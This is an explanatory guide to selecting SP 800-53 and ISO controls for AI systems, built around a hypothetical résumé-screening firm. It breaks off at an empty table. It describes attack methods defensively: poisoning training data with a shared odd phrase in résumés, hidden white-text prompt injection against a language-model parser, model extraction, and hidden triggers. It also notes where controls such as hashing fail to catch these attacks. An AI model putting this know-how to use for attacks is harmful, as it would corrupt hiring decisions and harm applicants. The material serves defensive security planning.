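# Selecting and Documenting Security Controls for AI Development and Use

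## What a security control is and what in an AI system needs one

A security control is a safeguard that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or the information in it. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means that it is there when someone needs it. A control may be technical (encryption), administrative (a rule that two people approve every change) or physical (a locked server room). Organisations have chosen and documented controls for ordinary computer systems for decades, and they now have to do the same for systems built around AI models. Much of the old practice still applies, but some of it is inadequate, mainly because a model gets its behaviour from data and an attacker can attack the model through that data.

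### One control and the vocabulary around it

A control catalogue is a published list of controls to choose from. Two widely used catalogues are Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NIST catalogue is mostly technology-neutral, so the same entry applies to a payroll database and to a neural network. NIST still revises it and issued a minor release, 5.2.0, in August 2025.

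A typical entry is AC-6 (sometimes written AC-06), least privilege, from the Access Control family. As reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, it limits users and programs acting on their behalf to the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". For example, a payroll clerk can open salary records but not install software, and a backup program can read files but not delete them.

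An organisation that wants more than the base control can add a control enhancement, which has its own number in brackets. For example, AC-6(1) covers who may access security functions, and AC-6(8) stops software from running with more privilege than the user running it has. The numbers do not rank enhancements by strength or importance.

Many controls and enhancements also contain blanks, called parameters, for the organisation to fill in. Some blanks are open, and others offer a fixed list of choices. AC-6(8) has an open blank for the software it covers. FedRAMP's *Access Control*, a page from the US government programme that vets cloud services, fills it with "any software except software explicitly documented". The choice matters because the control would cover far less if an organisation named only two programs. Once the organisation fills a blank, the value becomes part of the control,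 and NIST has assessors judge the implementation against the completed text.

An organisation starts from one of NIST's three baselines rather than the whole catalogue. The baselines are sets of controls for systems where a failure would do low, moderate or high harm. AC-6, for example, is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. The organisation then tailors the baseline by adding, removing or adjusting controls to fit its system.

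Choosing a control is part of deciding what to do about a risk. Suppose a firm finds that forty employees can edit a set of records but only three need to. It can reduce the risk by applying AC-6, avoid it by no longer keeping the records, share it through insurance or a contract, or accept it. Making that decision and choosing any controls that follow from it is called risk treatment, and the risk that remains afterwards is called residual risk. If the firm applies AC-6, the residual risk is that one of the three people who still have access misuses it or loses a password. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a report on securing AI systems for MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, says that protecting models through access control likewise leaves the insider threat largely in place.

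### Two working routines

US federal agencies generally follow the NIST Risk Management Framework, which has seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. To prepare, the organisation assigns roles, decides how much risk it will tolerate and identifies controls that several systems can share. It categorizes the system by the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. To select controls, it tailors the matching baseline and records the planned implementation in a system security plan, which describes the system and each of its controls. The baseline for a moderate system includes AC-6, so anyone who wants to leave it out has to explain why. The organisation then implements the controls, and assessors check whether they work and list what needs repair. A senior official decides whether to authorize the system, which means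 accepting the residual risk on the organisation's behalf. Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. In its guide to AI cybersecurity, the US defence department applies the framework to AI systems and calls for tailoring, but does not let anyone skip a step (DoD, 2025).

In the ISO cycle, the organisation first identifies what could go wrong with the information in scope, names an owner for each risk, estimates its likelihood and consequences, and compares the result with criteria it set beforehand. It then decides how to treat each risk and works out which controls it needs. After that, it checks those controls against Annex A to make sure it has overlooked nothing, and it lists and justifies them in a statement of applicability. The risk owners approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. Internal audits and management reviews follow at planned intervals, an outside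 body audits the organisation if it wants a certificate, and the findings lead to corrections and a fresh assessment. An organisation following ISO restricts access because it found a risk that called for restriction. The practical result is often the same as under NIST, but NIST documentation starts from a baseline set of controls rather than from the risks.

### The example: a firm that screens résumés

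A hypothetical hiring firm uses predictive AI to sort job applications. NIST describes predictive AI as analysing historical data to predict future outcomes. The workflow comes from a draft outline (NIST, 2026) in which a model scans résumés from the public, predicts which candidates will succeed and carries out the first screening, and is updated after successful or unsuccessful interviews and hires. NIST allows for a model on the firm's own premises or in a third party's cloud; the other details here are invented. The firm bought a ready-made model, trained it further on past hiring records and runs it on rented cloud servers. Applicants submit résumés through a public web portal, a parser turns each résumé into text and fields, the model scores it, and a recruiter looks at the ranked list and decides whom to interview. Recruiters enter the results in an applicant database. After each hiring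 round, a training pipeline, the software that prepares data and retrains the model, combines those results with the résumés and produces the next version. The IT manager owns the cloud account and the network. The software lead owns the portal, parser and pipeline, the data science lead owns the model, and the head of recruitment owns the applicant data and is accountable for how the firm uses the scores.

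### Four elements to protect

Kressel and colleagues divide an AI system into four elements. The environment is the network, computing and storage infrastructure. The platform is the operating system, the application software and the AI software. The model is the program that turns inputs into predictions or other outputs, and the data is what people use to train and tune it. They intend every risk to belong to at least one of the four. An attacker could do the following to each element in the hiring firm.

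| Element | In the hiring firm | Theft | Alteration | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Cloud servers, storage and network | Files copied from storage or in transit | A changed network setting or a tampered component | A flood of requests, or a power failure during training |
| Platform | Portal, parser and training pipeline | Logs that reveal when and how the firm hires | A compromised open-source library or a faulty configuration | Inputs crafted to tie up the scoring service |
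| Model | The scoring model | The model itself, or an imitation of it | Changed parameters or a hidden trigger | A deleted or corrupted model file |
| Data | Résumés and hiring results | Applicants' personal details | False résumés or falsified results | A lost training set with no usable backup |

The data row covers more than the definition above it. DoD asks for protection of input and output data as well as training data. The hiring firm has good reason to do the same, because a résumé that is an input in March may be used as training data by June.

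An attacker can steal a model in two ways. The first is to copy its weights, the learned numbers that largely make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model. The second is to send the model many inputs, collect the answers and use them to build a copy that behaves in much the same way, without access to the model file. Applicants to the hiring firm never see their scores, so the second method is hard from outside the firm. It would be much easier for an attacker with a recruiter's account.

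AC-6 is one of the minority of controls that Kressel and colleagues apply to all four elements. It governs who can administer the servers in the environment; which accounts can start the training pipeline on the platform; who can replace the current version of the model; and, for the data, who can edit a hiring result. Many of these users are programs. NIST suggests giving training pipelines, prediction services and monitoring tools separate identities, each limited to the datasets, model files and computing resources it needs.

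### Why ordinary controls are necessary and still fall short

An AI system runs on ordinary servers with ordinary passwords, so an attacker who can log in as an administrator does not need a sophisticated technique. Microsoft, whose AI security guidance adapts the 2013 edition of ISO 27001, tells organisations without a functioning security programme to build one first. In its draft, NIST likewise assumes that an organisation already has the moderate baseline in place. However, three properties of AI systems allow attacks that those controls were not designed to stop.

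The first is that a model learns its behaviour. In conventional software the behaviour is in the code, and a reviewer can read a change before it goes live. A model's behaviour can shift because the data shifted, even if the code stays the same. Data poisoning exploits this by tampering with the data a model learns from in order to change what it does. For example, a group of strong candidates might all put the same odd phrase in their résumés. If several of them are hired and the firm retrains its model on the hiring results, the new version may learn that the phrase predicts success and give a better score to anyone who uses it. The applicants used a portal meant for them, and the pipeline read the records it was supposed to read, so nobody exceeded their access and least privilege (AC-6) held throughout. Least privilege does help against a cruder version of the attack, in which someone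 inside the firm edits the hiring results directly. When the poisoned data arrives in ordinary applications, the firm needs some check on the data itself. Microsoft's guidance is to treat data a model received as input as new, untrusted data when someone wants to train on it.

Inputs can also act as instructions. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, receives instructions and data as one stream of text and has no dependable way to tell them apart. Prompt injection is an input written so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it in and indirect when it arrives in a web page or document that the model processes. The hiring firm's exposure depends on what it built. A model that computes a score from a fixed set of fields does not follow instructions, though a candidate can still craft a résumé to fool it. If the parser is a language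 model, white text on a white background could instruct it to report ten years of experience. Filters catch some injections, but Kressel and colleagues warn that a prompt need not look malicious to work. AC-6 limits the damage by restricting what the parser can do. If it can only read one résumé and write one record, an injected prompt cannot make it send out the whole applicant database.

The last property is that a model can retain information from its training data. Kressel and colleagues propose a test based on whether the model changed when it processed sensitive information. An unchanged model retained nothing from that exposure, but if the model changed, the organisation must assume that it now contains the information and protect it as it would protect the information itself. This rule is cautious, since a model will not reproduce every record it has seen, but it is hard to prove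 that any particular record cannot be recovered. NIST adds that extraction works better for an attacker who already knows part of what they are looking for, as many people trying to look up a former colleague's application would.

That rule disrupts the usual arrangement, in which software teams write code in a loosely guarded development environment and promote it step by step to a tightly guarded production one. A model that has learned from live job applications moves in the opposite direction when a data scientist copies it back to the development environment to work on the next version. The data scientist may have no permission to open the applicant database and still hold a file from which someone could recover parts of it. AC-6 covers this case only if the firm restricts access to the model file as strictly as access to the résumés.

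### Developing, fine-tuning and using a model

How much of this falls to a given organisation depends on how it came by its model. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the page of a project that adapts the catalogue to AI, has separate use cases for organisations that develop AI and for those that use or adapt it. (The project had "AI" in its name until October 2026, when NIST followed an executive order to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead. In control numbers such as SI-10 the letters still stand for System and Information Integrity.)

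A developer trains a model from scratch and holds everything worth attacking: the training data, the code and the weights. It can and must apply AC-6 to all of them. An organisation that fine-tunes takes an existing model and continues training it on its own data. It controls the new data and the new version, but inherits whatever the original developer put in, deliberately or by accident. Kressel and colleagues expect that most organisations will acquire their large language models because training one is so expensive, and that they will have little or no way to judge the risk of running them.

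An organisation that uses a supplier's model without training it further has the fewest things that need controls, particularly if the supplier also hosts the model. The organisation still decides which employees and programs can send requests, what information goes into them and who sees the answers. The supplier decides which of its own staff can reach the weights or read the requests, so the customer depends on the contract and on whatever evidence the supplier will share.

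The hiring firm fine-tunes an existing model and repeats this after every hiring round. It can name every person and program allowed to retrain its model, but it has no such list for the people who trained the original.

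## From threats to a list of controls

The hiring firm can name everyone who may retrain its model, but it still has to work out which controls it needs. One common way to do this has six steps:

1. List the assets, meaning anything that would cause harm if someone stole, altered or destroyed it.
2. List the threats to each asset.
3. Rate how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do.
4. Choose a treatment: reduce, avoid, share or accept the risk.
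5. For each risk to reduce, find controls that would interrupt the attack.
6. Record the risk that remains.

The asset list should name specific things, such as the table where recruiters enter hiring results, which has an owner, a location and a short list of accounts that can change it. An entry like "our AI" is too vague to protect. The firm's other assets include the résumés, the training set, the pipeline code, and the current and older model files. One asset can face several threats that need different controls. For example, someone could steal, delete or falsify the hiring results.

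Published tables help a firm list threats and find controls. The firm has to rate the threats itself, because their likelihood and harm depend on what it built and who can access it.

### Finding the threats

MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of attack techniques against AI systems, drawn from real attacks and demonstrations by security researchers. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, such as getting into the system or stealing data from it. Each technique has an identifier, such as AML.T0020 for poisoning training data.

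Most of the tactics also apply to ordinary computer systems, but two are specific to AI. CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS* describes them as the level of access an attacker has to a model and how the attacker prepares to attack it, such as by training a copy to practise on. At the hiring firm, applicants have the least access to the model, recruiters have more and data scientists have the most.

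ATLAS grows quickly, so a firm should record which release it used. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies as of September 2025, and CyberDefenders puts the May 2026 release at roughly 101 techniques. The September 2025 release added a field for the strength of the evidence behind each technique, which helps with rating likelihood later. "Feasible", for instance, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.

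The firm could also start from a diagram of its own system. In STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, the analyst draws how data flows between components and then looks for six kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) adapts the method for AI systems. It includes the statistical contamination of training data under tampering, which covers the odd phrase in the résumés even though no applicant changed anything without permission. The analyst maps the data flows, looks for threats at each boundary, draws the paths an attacker could take and picks mitigations by risk score.

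*TRACE* (2026), which surveys threat-modelling methods, reports that STRIDE depends on the quality of the diagram, produces too many threats for complicated systems and doesn't rank them. If the hiring firm's diagram left out the line from the applicant database back to the training pipeline, the firm would probably miss the poisoned résumés. ATLAS lists training-data poisoning as an attack, but it doesn't show that the firm's own portal is a way to do it, so it makes sense to use STRIDE and ATLAS together.

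### Rating likelihood and impact

Microsoft splits the likelihood of an attack into how available the model is to an attacker and how available the attack techniques are. It offers a sample matrix to start from and suggests that security architects, people who test AI systems by attacking them, and machine learning engineers fill in their own version together.

| Attack | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
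| Extraction (copying the model) | High | Low |
| Evasion (fooling the model with a crafted input) | High | Medium |
| Inference (learning facts about the training data) | Medium | Medium |
| Inversion (reconstructing training data) | Medium | High |
| Poisoning | Low | High |

The hiring firm should adjust these ratings. It should rate the likelihood of poisoning higher than in the matrix, because it accepts résumés from anyone and later trains on them. A low rating is reasonable if an attacker has to break into a guarded training environment first. The firm should probably rate extraction lower, since applicants never see their scores.

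Even the written criteria are ambiguous. Microsoft suggests a severity of "critical" for a model trained on sensitive personal data, but also lists the same kind of data under "high". Two careful people could therefore rate the résumé model differently without misreading the guidance.

### How SAFE-AI maps threats to controls

Kressel and colleagues built SAFE-AI around a table with forty rows, one for each threat. Each row describes the concern, then lists the SP 800-53 controls they consider relevant to it in separate columns for the environment, platform, model and data. A paragraph on residual risk and a related ATLAS identifier follow. Some threats share an identifier. For example, data poisoning, model poisoning and AI bias all have the identifier AML.T0020.

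The paper does not rate likelihood or impact, and it describes residual risk in words, for AI systems in general. It states that an attack on the power supply should leave little residual risk after proper planning. For prompt injection, it warns that the malicious text can come from any uncontrolled source, which limits how much the controls can reduce the risk.

The following table gives the control cells for two of the forty threats.

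| Element | Loss of models | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | AC-3 access enforcement; AC-6 least privilege; CM-7 least functionality; SC-37 out-of-band channels | SC-7 boundary protection; SC-8 transmission confidentiality and integrity |
| Platform | AC-3; AC-5 separation of duties; AC-6; AU-2 event logging; CM-5 access restrictions for change | None |
| Model | AC-3; AC-5; AC-6; AU-2; AU-3 content of audit records; CM-5; CM-7; SC-24 fail in known state; SI-20 tainting | SC-8 |
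| Data | AC-6 | AC-14 permitted actions without identification or authentication; CM-7; SC-8; SI-4 system monitoring; SI-10 information input validation |

The loss of a model means an attacker destroys or corrupts it, and Kressel and colleagues consider write access the main thing to control. In the hiring firm's environment, AC-3 makes the cloud storage refuse requests from accounts without permission, and AC-6 keeps the number of accounts with permission small. CM-7 switches off services the firm does not use, which leaves an attacker fewer ways in. SC-37 sends certain information, such as a recovery key, over a separate channel in case the attacker is watching the usual one.

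On the platform, AC-5 separates duties so that the person who writes the pipeline code cannot also release a model alone. CM-5 restricts who can change the software, and AU-2 sets which events the firm logs. The model cell repeats most of these and adds four controls. AU-3 requires each log entry to show who did what and when, and CM-7 appears again, this time for the model. SC-24 makes the scoring service fail in a planned way, for example by refusing to score instead of loading a half-written file. SI-20 puts a marker in the model so that the firm can recognise a stolen copy, which helps more against theft than against deletion. The data cell contains only AC-6.

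No control in the row on lost models would restore a deleted model. Backup (CP-9) is in a different row, on the limits of backups, under all four elements. The two residual risks listed in the row on lost models are an insider who already has access and corruption that nobody notices.

In the data-poisoning row, the environment cell contains SC-7, which controls traffic at the edge of the network, and SC-8, which protects data in transit from eavesdropping or tampering. The platform cell is empty, and the model cell contains SC-8 again. The data cell starts with AC-14, which requires the firm to decide what people can do without logging in (in this case, submit a résumé). CM-7 removes functions the data systems do not need, SC-8 protects the records as they move, SI-4 monitors for unusual activity, and SI-10 checks that inputs are valid.

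The residual risk here is more specific to AI. An organisation checks new data against "ground truth" data it believes to be good, but that data may be incomplete or unlike the data the system receives in use. The hiring firm might compare new résumés with those from the last three years. If the poisoning began two years ago, poisoned records would look normal.

In a second table, SAFE-AI lists the 100 controls it identifies as potentially affected by AI, with the elements each one applies to and the NIST baselines that include it. The table marks 78 of them as in the moderate baseline, another seven as only in the high baseline and fifteen as in none. An organisation with the moderate baseline in place therefore already has most of them, at least on paper. Input validation (SI-10) is one of these, so the hiring firm mainly needs to extend it to the training data, as well as the web forms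 it was probably already protecting. Provenance (SR-4), the practice of recording where a component or dataset came from, is in none of the baselines, so the firm would have to add it.

### The defence department's tables by life-cycle phase

DoD also took most of its threats from ATLAS but arranged them by phase: design and acquisition, development, deployment and use, and monitoring. Each phase has two tables. The first lists the threats with a general paragraph of mitigations. The second lists controls and marks whether each applies to the infrastructure layer, the AI model or both.

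The tables do not connect individual controls to individual threats. The deployment and use phase has 23 threats, ranging from denial of service to physical access, but only one paragraph of mitigations for all of them. The number of entries is a poor guide to importance, since 33 entries in the development list are enhancements of one control, SA-8, on engineering principles. DoD calls the tables a reasonable starting point and leaves the selection to the people responsible for each system.

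Poisoning shows how much the arrangement matters. DoD places "model poisoning" under development and includes in it adding data to the training set, changing its inputs or labels, and altering the learning process. It describes an attacker who gets into the training environment or compromises a supplier. Applicants to the hiring firm do not need to do either to poison its model.

SI-10, which covers input validation, appears only in the controls for deployment and use. That would suit a system that is trained once and then run, because validating inputs is mostly a concern once people are using it, but the hiring firm keeps training on the applications it receives. DoD names "Continue Training After Deployment" as a threat under deployment and use but doesn't explain it further. The firm therefore has to read the development and deployment lists together and check inputs at the point where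 applications become training data.

SAFE-AI is easier to use when someone already has a threat in mind, as the hiring firm does here. The defence department's tables suit a team that is about to start a phase and wants to know what should be in place. With either one, the team still needs to trace the attack through the actual system.

### Working through the poisoned résumés

In this attack, the firm hires several capable applicants who used an odd phrase, and the model learns to favour the phrase. In the next round, the attackers sell the phrase to weaker applicants, who get better scores than they should.

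The firm rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. It accepts any risk that scores 8 or less. These numbers, including those in the table, are invented for the example.

| | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new controls | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| After the new controls | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Anyone can apply, which raises the first likelihood rating, but the attackers need several people good enough to get hired, which lowers it to 3. The impact is 4 because a poisoned model could misjudge every applicant in a round, and people could lose interviews they deserved. A recruiter still looks at the list before deciding, which keeps the impact rating below 5.

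A score of 12 is over the limit, so the firm cannot accept the risk. The firm could avoid the risk by no longer retraining on live applications, but the model would then become outdated as the jobs change. Insurance might cover some of the cost afterwards, but it would not make the rankings fairer. The firm therefore decides to reduce the risk.

For each stage of the attack, the firm asks what could stop it. It cannot forbid unusual phrases in résumés. SI-10 at the portal can reject damaged or oversized files, but the attackers' files are valid. SI-10 is more useful just before the training set, where the pipeline can look for a phrase that was rare in earlier rounds but now appears in many unrelated résumés, and hold those records until a person has reviewed them.

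The firm adds three controls around it. The first is CM-3(2), testing and validating changes. Before a new version goes live, the data science lead tests it on pairs of résumés that are identical except for an unusual phrase, and blocks the release if the phrase changes the score. The second is CM-2(3), keeping previous configurations, which lets the firm go back to the last good model. Under the third, SR-4, the firm records which application and which hiring round each training record came from, so it can remove bad records and retrain. Microsoft likewise wants organisations to be able to trace a model to the data it learned from and to keep a full copy of that data.

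The firm lowers the likelihood to 2 because it judges that the input check and the test make a successful attack less likely. It can also undo the damage more quickly, so it lowers the impact to 3. The new score of 6 is within the limit. The head of recruitment accepts the remaining risk and signs the record, which also describes that risk in words: attackers could use ordinary phrases instead of an odd one, or spread the poisoned résumés over several rounds, and a reviewer might notice nothing.

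The four ratings and the limit of 8 are judgements. The scores are calculated from those ratings, so a score of 12 does not mean twice as much risk as a score of 6. If a more sceptical colleague left the likelihood at 3 after the new controls, the score would be 9 and the firm would have to do more. Labels also depend on the scale. *STRIDE-AI* treats a score above 20 as critical, but on the hiring firm's scale only the maximum of 25 would qualify.

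Some of the facts behind the ratings can be measured, such as how many résumés enter the training set each round, how many the firm holds back and how long it takes to restore an older model. The firm should record these next to the scores so that later readers can see what the judgement was based on.

An organisation can also derive controls from a group of attacks rather than a single one. After a series of incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, MITRE (2026) mapped the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that the attackers relied on. A control at a chokepoint is efficient because it interrupts several attacks at once. In the hiring firm, the chokepoint is the release of a new model. The test before release could catch a poisoned training set whether it came from applicants or from an employee who falsified results.

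### Gaps in the tables

An element can be at risk even if its cell in SAFE-AI is empty. The platform cell for data poisoning is empty, although the poisoned résumés pass through the portal, the parser and the pipeline, all parts of the platform. The row on model poisoning has only one control, SR-3 (supply chain controls and processes), in its four cells. In the same row, SAFE-AI recommends limiting access to models and data, testing continually and keeping a record of normal performance, all of which have matching controls elsewhere in SP 800-53.

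Some of the missing controls are in neighbouring rows. SAFE-AI lists provenance under the threat of unvetted changes to data, and SI-10 for the platform under attempts to evade a model. Its summary table marks provenance for the platform and the model but not for data, although the threat table lists it for data too. Anyone using SAFE-AI should read every row related to a threat before deciding that a control is unnecessary.

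A threat can also be missing altogether. The table Kressel and colleagues published in April 2025 has no rows for techniques added to ATLAS since then. They also point out that accidents can have the same consequences as attacks. A recruiter who enters results in the wrong column can spoil the hiring firm's training data, and a catalogue of attacks will not include that mistake.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) compares several threat catalogues on seven aspects of coverage. It gives MITRE ATLAS a "yes" for AI security, a "partial" for supply chain and life cycle, and a "no" for systems of several agents or tools. Cisco sells security products, and its own framework got a "yes" on all seven aspects, so the comparison should not be treated as conclusive. The "no" on agents and tools is particularly doubtful, since ATLAS had added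 techniques for AI agents a few months earlier. The low mark for content safety is easier to defend, but harmful output is a different problem from an attack on a system, and most ATLAS users would not expect the catalogue to cover it.

### Relevant controls and effective ones

A table can show the firm that a control is relevant to a threat, but not whether the control works against a particular attack. SC-8 appears in three of the four data-poisoning cells. Its encryption helps against someone who alters records on their way to the training pipeline, but it does nothing against the résumé attack, because the phrase was already in the file when the applicant uploaded it.

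Checking a dataset's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data does, has the same limitation. Microsoft recommends it to catch unauthorised changes, but if the firm calculates the hash after the poisoned records have entered the dataset, later checks will not detect them.

The firm can find out more by attacking its own system. Suppose the data science lead adds 40 fake résumés with an odd phrase to a copy of the training data, and the input check holds back 30 of them (again, invented figures). That measurement is a better reason for lowering the likelihood than SI-10's appearance in a table. The firm would still know little about how well the check works against attackers who choose common words. MITRE (2026) has been preparing tools for similar exercises, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, and planned to release the code publicly.

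Published tests also cover threats unevenly. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) reviewed 22 studies in which researchers attacked AI agents and released materials for repeating the work. Most of the evidence concerned prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), poisoning of an agent's memory and attacks through its tools. Sixteen of the studies tested a single agent, and six tested several agents together. Researchers may test a threat often only because it is convenient to study, so a threat with few experiments is not necessarily rare.

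### Measuring coverage and agreement

Measuring what share of the real threats a method finds requires a trusted list of those threats, and for AI systems there often isn't one. *PriMod4AI* (2026), which presents a tool for finding privacy threats in AI systems, had no expert-made answer key for its full range of threats, so it instead measured how often two language models agreed with each other.

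They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If P<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which two raters agree and P<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by luck, then

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

Suppose two people go through 100 possible threats and agree on 90. If both mark most threats as absent, they might agree on 80 by chance. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.5, well below the raw agreement of 90 per cent. People usually read values above 0.75 as substantial agreement or better. Even a perfect kappa would not prove that the list is right, because two models with similar training can miss the same threat.

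*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) comes closer to measuring coverage. The researchers had a catalogue of threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. They ran STRIDE-GPT, which generates STRIDE threats automatically, once on each of five versions of the system. A language model then judged which threats in the catalogue the tool had found, and the researchers looked for threats the tool found that the catalogue lacked. The design is sensible, but they acknowledge that using the same definitions in both analyses may have made them agree more. The comparison also treats the catalogue as the standard and would not reveal a threat missing from both lists.

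Expert opinion is another option. In *Auspex* (2025), security experts reviewed threat scenarios that an AI tool had written for eight systems and generally found them clear. They also judged whether individual scenarios were false alarms. Those judgments help in deciding whether to trust a listed threat, but they cannot show how many threats the tool missed. The tool was for computer systems in general, so the results may not apply to AI.

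### What experts disagree about

Asking more experts may not settle the hiring firm's ratings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over repeated rounds, a procedure known as a Delphi study, and found several kinds of disagreement. The study covered AI risks to society, a much broader subject than attacks on one system, but the same disagreements come up inside a firm.

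Better evidence could in principle have resolved the experts' disagreements about who is vulnerable to a risk. The hiring firm has a question of this kind, how often groups of applicants use the same unusual phrase, and can search its old résumés for the answer. The experts' disagreements about who should be responsible were mostly about values. If the ready-made model turns out to contain a hidden trigger, the firm cannot use data to decide how to divide the blame between the supplier and the buyer who did not test it.

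When rating severity, the experts disagreed most at the extremes. The researchers suggest agreeing on clearer examples of each level of harm, which the firm could do in an afternoon. It might define an impact of 4 as "a whole hiring round is unreliable" and 5 as "we cannot tell which past rounds were reliable". Its managers may still disagree about the rating, but they will be using the same definitions.

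The experts did not rate how effective or practical mitigations are, so the firm will not find a figure there for how much SI-10 lowers the risk of poisoned résumés. The firm's own test with planted records is better evidence than anyone's general opinion.

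## Adapting a general control catalogue to AI

The hiring firm arrived at SI-10, CM-3(2), CM-2(3) and SR-4 by following one attack through its system. Doing the same for every threat would take a long time, and most firms that screen résumés with a model would reach similar answers. It makes more sense for people who know a particular kind of system to adapt the general controls to it once and publish the changes as a starting point for others. NIST calls a published set of such changes an overlay.

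### What tailoring can change

Starting from the moderate baseline, the hiring firm can change four things:

- The selection of controls. It can add provenance (SR-4) or leave out a control for equipment it doesn't have.
- The parameter values. RA-5, on scanning for vulnerabilities, has a blank for how often to scan, and the firm could write "monthly".
- The wording of a control. It could extend CM-3(2), on testing changes, so that "changes" explicitly includes a new version of the model.
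- The guidance. NIST prints a discussion after each control, and the firm can add notes on what the control means for a model without altering what it requires.

Pillitteri and Vassilev's (2025) NIST webinar slides, *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, also list scoping and compensating controls. Scoping means deciding where in a system a control applies. A compensating control replaces one the organisation can't implement.

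A new control, value or wording changes what assessors check, and so what the firm has to do. Guidance is only advice, so a firm could ignore NIST's notes on AI and still satisfy the control.

An overlay can make any of these changes for a whole class of systems. Any organisation or industry group can write one, and NIST does not require anyone to use the overlays it publishes for AI. An overlay may list every control, but the two AI overlays described below mostly state what differs from a baseline. A firm that already runs the baseline can then see the few new requirements, which would be hard to find among hundreds of familiar ones in a complete list. The short form also keeps the overlay from contradicting the catalogue, because it doesn't redefine the catalogue's controls.

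An overlay of this kind has the disadvantage of being incomplete on its own. The reader also needs the right edition of the catalogue, and a firm that never implemented the baseline would get refinements to controls it doesn't have.

### NIST's overlay project

On 14 August, NIST (2025) announced a series of AI overlays called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), along with a concept paper and an online discussion channel. It proposed five use cases. NIST later planned to publish the overlays as volumes of Interagency Report (IR) 8605, with the first volume covering the method.

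| Use case | What it covers | Planned volume |
|---|---|---|
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Models that forecast outcomes from past data | IR 8605A |
| Adapting and using generative AI | Employees using a language model for summaries or analysis | IR 8605B |
| Controls for AI developers | Protecting a model and the other products of its development | IR 8605C |
| Using a single AI agent | A system that plans and acts with little supervision | IR 8605D |
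| Using several AI agents | Agents that coordinate their actions | IR 8605D |

The hiring firm falls under the predictive use case. If its parser is a language model, the firm would also need the generative overlay, and NIST intends organisations to combine overlays in this way. The fit would be imperfect because, according to Pillitteri and Vassilev, the generative use case concerns employees using a model for internal work, whereas the firm's parser reads documents from strangers.

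For developers, NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a mapping from SP 800-53 to two existing sets of NIST practices, one on secure software development for generative AI and one on preventing the misuse of powerful models. A developer could then meet those practices through the control process it already runs.

NIST's schedule for the overlays has slipped. It first hoped to issue a draft overlay for public comment early in the US government's fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it published an annotated outline of the predictive overlay and moved the target for drafts of IR 8605 and IR 8605A to the third fiscal quarter, which ended on 30 June. When NIST updated the project's main page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October 2026, the page still had the January outline and no announcement of either draft. The drafts therefore appear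 to be almost four months late. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

The October update also renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS. The change resulted from President Trump's order of 29 September 2026, which told US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the text, which applies to websites, reports and policy documents but does not require agencies to change what they have already issued. The January outline kept its old title, so a reader searching for NIST's work on AI security now has to try both names.

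MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the order defines "Super Intelligence" to cover the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, so even a model that ranks résumés counts. The abbreviation causes more confusion in security documents, where an "SI control" could now mean one from the System and Information Integrity family or any control for an AI system. It is safer to write the number or the full name.

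### The outline for predictive AI

NIST built the January outline around two workflows. One is the hiring firm's résumé screening. In the other, a model reads sensor data from equipment, predicts failures and creates repair orders, and the organisation updates the model based on which repairs turned out to be necessary. The main difference is that anyone can send a résumé, while the sensor data comes from the organisation's own equipment.

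The method has three steps:

1. Take the attacks and mitigations in NIST's published taxonomy of attacks on AI and match them to controls in SP 800-53.
2. Identify which of those controls the organisation should already have because they are in the moderate baseline.
3. Tailor the controls to the use case.

An earlier version had four steps. Pillitteri and Vassilev began with a use case and a risk assessment, then chose and tailored controls, and finally compared the result with the controls an organisation already had. Their example for model poisoning listed eleven controls, including least privilege, change control, input validation and integrity checks, with an ellipsis to show there could be more. SAFE-AI lists one control for the same threat, which is a good reason not to treat either list as complete.

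The January method drops the final comparison and assumes that the moderate baseline is in place, understandably, since NIST cannot know what each reader has implemented. NIST also said that it would revisit the assumption and asked for alternatives. But the hiring firm still has to make the comparison. It might find, for example, that it counts CM-3 as implemented because it applies change control to the portal's code, but has never applied it to model files.

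The assumption matters most where NIST adds an enhancement without listing the base control. If the hiring firm had never implemented boundary protection (SC-7), it would gain little from adding SC-7(10).

NIST worked through eleven controls as examples. Five are in the moderate baseline, and the other six are enhancements added to it.

| Control | In the moderate baseline | Phases | What NIST adds for predictive AI |
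|---|---|---|---|
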